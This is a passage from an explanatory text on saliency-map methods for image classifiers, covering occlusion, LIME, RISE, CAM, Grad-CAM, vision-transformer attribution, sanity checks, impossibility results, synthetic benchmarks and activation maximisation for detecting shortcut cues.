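Every fill produces an image unlike those in the training set. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by blacking out patches 16 pixels wide. When they did this to a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Across many photographs with half the patches blacked out, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Even with a quarter of the image blacked out, its new labels had little to do with the original ones.

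A single grey square probably disrupts the classifier less than a scatter of black patches, but Wang and colleagues note that part of any drop in the score may still come from the covering itself. Jain and colleagues found that ResNets handled missing patches much better after retraining on images with half their patches removed. But retraining produces a different network, and a map of the new one may not show what the old one relied on.

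Occlusion can also miss cues that matter. In the previous section's example, either the arm or the dumbbell is enough to bring the score to its cap. Covering only one of them therefore leaves the score unchanged, and the map is blank.

### Covering many parts at once: LIME and RISE

Covering several regions together, in many different combinations, gets around this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. After running the network on each copy, it fits a weighted sum that predicts the class's probability from which superpixels are visible. The weights $w$ are those that minimise

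$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w^\top z'\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability the network gives copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies closer to the original count for more. LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero weight (Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for photographs), so that a person can take in the result.

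Some copies lack both the arm and the dumbbell, so LIME can give credit to each. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this advantage on product-review classifiers they had built to use at most ten known features per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. A method that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single feature often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence about redundant cues, though deleting a word is a much cleaner change than greying out part of a photograph.

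Google's Inception network gave a photograph containing an acoustic guitar a 32% probability of "electric guitar" and 24% of "acoustic guitar". LIME's map for "electric guitar" marked the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. But LIME can only find cues confined to part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it couldn't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the colour is everywhere. And because LIME's fitted model adds up a separate contribution from each region, it can't represent a cue that matters only when another is present.

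RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) does without superpixels, which may not follow the boundaries of what the network uses. It starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each to 1 or 0 at random, with equal chances. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that some areas go dark. The value at pixel $\lambda$ is

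$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. This is roughly the average probability of the class when that pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the match is exact only if each mask value is 0 or 1, and smooth enlargement also produces values in between. A pixel the network ignores doesn't get zero. It gets about the average probability over all the masks, so only the differences within a map carry information.

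Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Masking every pixel separately would have needed far more, and tiny scattered changes can shift a network's output unpredictably. In one of their examples, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the only black sheep. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The map supports the idea that the black sheep led the network to report a cow, but only checking the training photographs could confirm that black sheep were rare in them.

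They also scored the maps with a deletion test like the one Kasmi and colleagues used for wavelets, where a lower score is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and the sliding square 0.142. The test hides pixels, as RISE does, so it may favour RISE for reasons unrelated to what the network uses on an intact photograph.

Hiding half the picture at a time also worsens the problem of unfamiliar images. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches in each. For ResNet-50, the maps were hardly more similar to each other than random ones would have been. A LIME map made with one fill colour is therefore weak evidence that a convolutional network relies on a shortcut.

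### Class activation mapping

Heatmaps from late layers can be made without covering any of the image. The channels of the last convolutional layer respond to complex things such as parts of objects, and each still has a separate activation for every position in a coarse grid. If the class score is a simple sum over those channels, each position's contribution is easy to calculate.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built networks in which this is true. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each channel over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and computes the class scores directly from the averages. Let $A^j_{uv}$ be the activation of channel $j$ at row $u$ and column $v$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_{kj}$ the weight of channel $j$ for class $k$. Leaving out the constant, the class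 score is

$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} A^j_{uv} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\;\underbrace{\sum_j w_{kj} A^j_{uv}}_{M^k_{uv}}.$$

The quantity $M^k_{uv}$ is the class activation map. Its average over all positions equals the class score, so it divides the score exactly among the cells of the grid. For "barbell", which is very similar to "dumbbell", the paper's example maps highlight the plates, as one would hope.

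Most networks of the time didn't have this structure. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of three well-known networks and retrained them, which raised the error rate by 2 to 3 percentage points for two of them. AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. On ImageNet's box-drawing task, their best network had an error rate of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for drawing the boxes, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan's gradient maps.

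### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Where no single weight connects a channel to a class, they used the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions:

$$\alpha_{kj} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}, \qquad L^k_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j \alpha_{kj} A^j_{uv}\Big).$$

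In a network with global average pooling, each of these gradients equals $w_{kj}/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Because of that removal, the map shows evidence for the class but not against it.

The maps are coarse because late layers have few positions. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, and in many newer ones it has 7 by 7. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 7-by-7 map has 49 numbers, each covering a cell 32 pixels wide, so a hand and the bar it grips can fall in the same cell. The smooth blobs in published heatmaps come from enlarging these small maps. A neuron this late in the network also takes input from an area much larger than its own cell, so a highlight over the dumbbell may partly reflect the arm next to it. Earlier layers would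 give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps were worse at separating one class from another.

Grad-CAM became a common default anyway because it works on any convolutional classifier without retraining, and needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps also depend clearly on the class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the "cat" map marks only the cat. To get sharper detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by one from guided backpropagation. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, brings back the weaknesses of guided backpropagation.

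They also used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each. It did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set without enlarging it, test accuracy rose to 90%. The maps alone would have been weak evidence that the network relied on gender, since a face also carries information about age and expression. The pattern of errors and the gain from rebalancing make the evidence much stronger.

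Grad-CAM and occlusion often rank regions of an image quite differently, so it would be a mistake to treat Grad-CAM as a version of occlusion that needs less computation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of only 0.254. Guided backpropagation's correlation with occlusion was lower still, at 0.168, and they took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network.

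### Maps for vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers. In the original design, the network cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In each attention layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, and the network recomputes the weights for each image. The network computes the class scores from an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the rest.

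Attention rollout uses those weights as a map. A layer has several sets of them, called heads, and rollout averages these into a matrix $A_L$ for layer $L$. It then combines the layers by

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information each token carries forward unchanged. The class token's row of the final matrix gives one number per patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the procedure has no theoretical justification. For finding shortcuts it has a more specific drawback, which is that the class appears nowhere in the formula. The map for "dumbbell" is the same as the map for any other class.

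Several newer methods make the map specific to a class by weighting the attention with gradients of the class score. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes one that weights each head before the rollout and another that uses gradients with respect to the attention weights. Researchers often use both class-specific maps and plain rollout. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses both on photographs of birds, and argues that plain rollout is still informative there because each photograph contains a single labelled object. Plain rollout is reasonable for studying where attention goes, but it can't establish whether a branch in the photograph adds to the score of a particular species.

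Grad-CAM also works on transformers if one arranges the patch tokens back into a grid. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They recommend Grad-CAM as a default that needs little compute, except for transformers with linear attention, a faster substitute for standard attention. On the original transformer design, the brightest point of the map fell inside the box around the object 93% of the time. On one linear-attention network, it did so only 55% of the time, less often than a random point would (61%).

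These figures need to be read with caution. No method tested put more than 60% of its map inside the object's exact outline, though some of the rest may fall on background that the networks really use. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed blob in the centre of the frame, made without using the photograph, beat most real methods on one measure of localisation.

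A deletion test gave a different ranking. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied both methods to a small transformer trained on an industrial inspection dataset. Rollout scored 0.221, where lower is better, and Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than the 0.480 for a random map. The choice of layer may explain part of Grad-CAM's poor score. Its maps came from the last transformer layer, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues point out that the patch tokens at the end of the network receive no gradient, because only the class token feeds the score. They took their own maps from slightly earlier in the network. Anyone applying Grad-CAM to a transformer should therefore report which layer they used.

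Researchers have also extended relevance propagation to transformers. One version, AttnLRP, has rules for standard attention, but not for newer designs that attend within small windows or merge patches. *HiLRP* reports that applying AttnLRP to these designs can make the total relevance shrink to zero or grow several times over, while the map still looks sensible and passes localisation tests. It instead breaks the designs down into four basic operations, each with a rule that keeps the total constant.

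Transformers also allow occlusion without a fill colour. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the patches they wanted to hide. Their transformer mostly kept its original label or moved to a related one, and LIME maps made this way did better than random maps in a deletion test, whereas LIME maps for ResNet-50 did not. The method works for the original transformer design, but not for designs that merge neighbouring patches, which need a complete grid. Redundant cues also remain a problem, because a transformer that keeps its label with large parts of the photograph missing will often keep it when a single cue is removed.

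### Choosing a method

The times below are averages per photograph from *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured on a single graphics processor. They are useful only as orders of magnitude because they depend on settings such as the number of masks. The paper also reports a shorter time for SmoothGrad than for a single gradient, even though SmoothGrad is supposed to average many gradients.

| Method | Access needed | Time per map | Resolution | Question it answers |
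|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.03 s | Pixel | Which small changes would move the score? |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.5 s | Pixel | How does the score's difference from a baseline divide among the pixels? |
| Occlusion | Output only | 11 s | Size of the square | How far does the probability fall if this region alone is hidden? |
| LIME | Output only | 1.5 s | Superpixel | Which regions best predict the probability when others are hidden at random? |
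| RISE | Output only | 0.7 s | Smoothed 7 × 7 grid | How high is the probability, on average, when this area is visible? |
| Class activation mapping | Late activations and final weights, in a network with average pooling | One forward pass | Usually 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 | How much does each position add to the class score? |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | 0.03 s | Usually 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 | Where are the late-layer patterns that raise this class's score? |
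| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 0.04 s | Patch | Which patches feed into the class token, whatever the class? |
| AttnLRP | Every layer, with a rule for each operation | 0.06 s | Pixel | How does the class score divide among the pixels? |

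## Checking that a saliency map depends on the model

A saliency map of a bird usually contains the bird's outline, which makes the map look right. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws the same outline without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps of three photographs with edge-detector pictures of the same photographs, and some of the pairs were strikingly alike. Someone who expects the network to use the beak will find a beak in both, so seeing one in the saliency map doesn't show that the network uses it.

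A one-layer network shows where the edges can come from. Suppose it slides a 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over a grey image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest to get a score $f$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring neurons are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and some aren't, so the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears even if the filter is random and has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

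### Random weights and shuffled labels

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests of whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned. The weight test starts with a map from a trained network. It replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and makes the map again, then repeats this for each layer below until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.

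For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the real labels, the maps can't be showing anything about how images relate to their labels. They ran this test on small grey images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST), not on photographs.

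They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- The Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with the signs kept.
- The same correlation after removing the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each map.

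Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, because their maps barely changed no matter how many layers had random weights. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit.

For integrated gradients and for the gradient times the input, the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline, so the photograph stays visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. This is a good reason to draw such maps with their signs, even though maps without signs often look clearer.

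### Whether the photographs decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map of a trained network should mark the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same, so a match between the two is weak evidence against the method. Most ImageNet photographs also have one object in the centre.

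They proposed comparing maps over several tasks. Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random network. The effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. The original test includes only the usual task. Yona and Greenfeld added one in which the network had to detect whether someone had deleted the bottom half of a digit. For an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map of this network was clearly different from that of a random one.

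Yona and Greenfeld also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The network's guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, while a random network's map highlighted both. Plain gradients did equally well. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients and may be too weak to distinguish between most methods.

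Their evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, a practice the tests were meant to replace. It does show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the network, so the original failure isn't universal. But their networks had to ignore one of the objects completely to do well. A network can use both a dumbbell and an arm, and a method that distinguishes an espresso from a baboon may still fail to show how much the arm matters.

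### Why noise passes

The weight test has a more awkward flaw, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found in the similarity measure. One factor of SSIM for two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why they do so well.

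Binder and colleagues show that the test also relies on a false assumption, that a correct map should change completely when the top layers become random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the score depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Parts of the image that produce high activations also tend to keep a large influence. Suppose two groups of inputs of equal size feed a neuron, and those in one group are at least ten times as active as those in the other. If the weights are random and both groups contribute positively, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

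Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. Because the network still behaved much as before, a good saliency map should have changed little.

Binder and colleagues then compared methods by blurring the 30 highest-ranked patches on each map, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the order in the weight test. The researchers admit that blurring produces odd images and that the result depends on the kind of blur. They accept the weight test for detecting whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not for ranking methods that pass. Others still use it for ranking. *On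 the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), for example, uses it to pick the best method for each of three sets of satellite and aerial images.

A map can pass the weight test without being specific to one class. *CASE* (2025) compares the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes. Grad-CAM often marked much the same pixels for both, especially on the ResNet and VGG networks. That isn't always a mistake, because if the two classes are dog breeds, the same ears may count in favour of both.

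### A watermark that the network may not use

A saliency map is useful for finding shortcuts only if it changes when a network stops relying on a particular cue. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the training set. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a faint watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

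The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. On similar test images, they rated a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time, but this fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. For the networks trained on the second version, the figure was 89% on both test sets.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested the deconvolutional network, integrated gradients, the related method Gradient SHAP, and two versions of relevance propagation. In all three groups of networks, the maps gave pixels under a watermark about twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful or irrelevant cue in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in that figure. The watermark stood out most for networks trained without watermarks, and a simple edge filter produced a similar pattern.

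This result is the most damaging for anyone using these methods to find shortcuts. A well-known earlier study used relevance propagation and concluded that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. That conclusion may well have been right, but the map might have marked the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

The result has three limits. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the maps, and in the weight test the signs were the part of integrated gradients that changed most. They also didn't test Grad-CAM, occlusion or plain gradients. Finally, some of the importance given to the watermark may be real. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when one appeared, so it must have affected their scores.

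### Deleting the marked pixels

Other checks keep the weights fixed and change the photograph. One is the deletion test, which removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and gives a good map a low score. Another is the insertion test, which adds pixels in that order and gives a good map a high score.

These tests measure the original network, but the half-deleted photographs are unlike its training images. In 2018, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). They deleted the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a retrained network still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact photographs. Much of the accuracy lost in ordinary deletion tests must therefore come from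 the images being unfamiliar and not from missing information. In ROAR, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels.

Retraining changes what the test measures, though. Suppose a network relies on arms to recognise dumbbells, and a correct map marks the arms. After the arms are removed, the new network can learn to use the dumbbells instead, so its accuracy may not fall and the correct map may get a bad score. The holes can also reveal the class, because deleting every pixel of a dumbbell leaves a dumbbell-shaped hole. ROAR is better at measuring how much information about the class a set of pixels contains than at finding what a particular network used.

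Even without retraining, deletion scores can miss large differences between maps. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, trained a small network on 8 × 8 pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class, so the pixels a map should mark are known in advance. When the shape moved around, its overlap with the maps (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.540 for integrated gradients and 0.225 for plain gradients, but both methods had a deletion score of 0.455. On rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, integrated gradients, plain gradients and a random map all had a deletion score of 0.479.

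One reason is that the tests use only how the map ranks the pixels. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that the scores don't reflect the size of the map's values, or any noise that leaves the ranking unchanged. Two maps can get the same score even if one gives the arm 1% of the credit and the other gives it 40%.

### What complete and linear methods can't guarantee

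Part of the problem is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are complete and linear. Complete means, as before, that the values in the map add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

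An example with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Let $x$ be the strength of a watermark, with $x = 0$ in the baseline and $x = 1$ in the photograph. Because $x$ is the only feature, completeness requires the map to give it the value $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between 0 and 1.

| Class score | Value in the map | Effect of making the watermark slightly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Score rises |
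| min(1, 2x) | 1 | No change |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | Score falls |
| min(x, 1 − x) | 0 | Score falls |

When the value is 1, the score may rise, fall or stay the same, and the network may still use the watermark even if the value is 0.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose someone uses the value in the map to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a watermark. Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct "yes" for the hardest network that does respond, and specificity the chance of a correct "no" for the hardest one that doesn't. Then

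$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the photograph and any value of the map, some network has both. Its output follows that behaviour near the photograph and changes further away in whatever way gives the map that value.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes in question, as a black image normally does. The second is that the set of networks considered includes the ones the proof constructs, which are piecewise linear away from the photograph and can be represented with ReLUs. If we know that the score is a weighted sum, the theorem doesn't apply and the map is reliable. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which answer the question if the changes are small enough.

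This is a worst-case result, and the maps might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. On three sets of small images, integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. These experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, but a shortcut usually covers many pixels, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a map can find a shortcut such as an arm.

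An alternative is to change the suspected feature and run the network again, many times. For a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response larger than 1% in over 90% of cases, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this only works for a cue that someone already suspects.

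*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated features, such as arms and dumbbells, can be both faithful and stable. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different cues, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change from one to the other. This is less of a problem for finding shortcuts, because the aim is to understand one network, and two networks' maps may differ and both be correct.

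### Benchmarks with a known answer

For an ordinary photograph nobody knows the correct map, and the object's outline is no substitute, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes. Recent benchmarks therefore use artificial images. The most influential is FunnyBirds, a 2023 set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes that differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The training images include birds with parts missing, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. The true importance of part $S_j$ is the drop in the network's output when it disappears:

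$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

*ConEx* (2026) describes the scoring method, which adds up a map's values inside each part and averages three scores. These measure whether the map includes the parts that matter, whether it weights them correctly, and whether it changes when the class changes.

FunnyBirds solves the problem of strange images without retraining a separate network for every map. But removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the full score, removing only one changes nothing, so both are assigned a "true" importance of zero. Integrated gradients would give half the credit to each and receive a lower score for it.

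Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned these birds into black-and-white silhouettes and tested six methods on a ResNet-50. The table gives their results and those of Katakam, who proposed two of the winning methods. AGOP-Weighted multiplies each pixel's gradient by the typical size of its gradients over the training set. AGOP-Global uses only that typical size, so its map is the same for every image.

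| Images | Measure | Best method | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | Similarity to the true importances (at most 1) | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.380 | 0.380 | Not given |
| Bird silhouettes | Separating important pixels from random ones | LIME, 0.932 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| 8 × 8, brighter shape in a fixed place (Katakam) | Overlap with the shape | AGOP-Weighted, 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
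| 8 × 8, shape multiplied into the background | Overlap with the shape | AGOP-Global, 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 8 × 8, moving and turning shape | Overlap with the shape | Integrated gradients, 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Rendered scenes | Overlap with the objects | SmoothGrad, 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

No method scored best on every measure. On the silhouettes, the methods' similarity scores ranged only from 0.293 to 0.380 and varied far more between images than between methods. LIME's 0.932 mostly reflects how well its superpixels separate the bird from the background. It had the lowest similarity score because it didn't divide the importance correctly among the parts. A method like that could show a researcher that the network responded to the weightlifter, but not whether it used the arm or the dumbbell.

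Katakam's results depend heavily on the task. Integrated gradients was by far the best method when the shape moved, but worse than a random map when the shape was multiplied into the background. Every method failed on a fourth task, where the class depended on a combination of pixels and no pixel was informative alone. On the rendered scenes, the closest of these to photographs, even the best overlap was only slightly above a random map's.

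*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes a benchmark for real photographs that divides each ImageNet image into 16 squares and compares a saliency map's ranking of the squares with the effect of deleting each one. An arm and the dumbbell it holds may well share a square, in which case the benchmark can't separate their effects.

In the newest large comparison on ImageNet, Myana and colleagues used ordinary deletion and insertion tests to evaluate their own method, ERIG, on six networks, including three vision transformers. ERIG follows the same path as integrated gradients but divides each change in the score among the pixels according to their squared gradients. It smooths these squared gradients so that the change isn't all assigned to a few noisy pixels. ERIG had the best deletion score on four networks, and IDGI, an earlier method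 that uses squared gradients without smoothing, had the best on the other two. Across all the tests of this kind, ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was only 0.44%. SmoothGrad came last in the insertion test on all six networks, although it had the best overlap on Katakam's rendered scenes.

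## Generating an image that a class responds to

A saliency map can mark only what is in the photograph, so it can highlight an arm only if someone chooses a photograph that has one. Feature visualisation starts instead from a blank or random image, and a program changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen part of the network. Arms appear in photographs of dumbbells whether or not the network uses them, but an arm appears in a generated image only if something in the procedure put it there.

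### From single neurons to classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and called it activation maximisation. They wanted to know what neurons above the first layer respond to. One option was to look up the training images that activate a neuron most, but perhaps only part of each image is responsible, and it's hard to tell which part by looking. They searched instead for the image

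$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\|x\|$ is the size of the image, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a fixed size $\rho$, the program could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer neuron, which computes a weighted sum of pixels, the answer is the neuron's own filter, scaled to size $\rho$.

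For higher layers, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the image a small step along the gradient, rescaling it each time. They had trained their networks without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They tried nine random starts per neuron, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same picture, though this no longer held for patches 20 pixels wide.

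Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to their ImageNet classifier, which has a labelled output for each class, so they knew in advance which output to maximise for "dumbbell". In a network trained without labels, someone has to work out what each neuron stands for. Mordvintsev and colleagues used the same approach as Simonyan's group in a 2015 Google post. They report that it doesn't work very well by itself, so they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

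### The objective and the loop

Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed size with a penalty. The class image for class $k$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f_k(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the class score and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the squared size of the image counts against it. They measured pixel values relative to the average training image, so an image of all zeros is that average, and the penalty is for departing from it. The program then works as follows:

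1. Start from the zero image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, or from random noise, as Google did.
2. Run the network forward to get the class score and backward to get the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Change the image by a small step of size $\epsilon$: $\;x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\left(\partial f_k/\partial x - 2\lambda x\right)$.
4. Repeat until the objective stops rising, then add the average training image back for display.

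Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, this loop keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It uses the same gradient as the plain saliency map, but recomputes it each time the image changes.

Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, the strength of a dumbbell $d$ and the strength of an arm $a$. Let the dumbbell score be $2d + a$ and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. The objective is

$$2d + a - 0.5\,(d^2 + a^2),$$

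and its gradient is $2 - d$ for the dumbbell and $1 - a$ for the arm. With a step size of 0.5, the loop goes like this:

| Step | Dumbbell | Arm | Score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 4.38 | 2.46 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

The best image has a dumbbell of strength 2 and an arm of strength 1. The arm appears because it adds to the score, and it is half as strong as the dumbbell because its weight is half as large. Halving $\lambda$ would double both strengths, which changes the picture's contrast but not its contents. A cue with a weight of 0.1 would also appear, at strength 0.1, though a person might not notice it.

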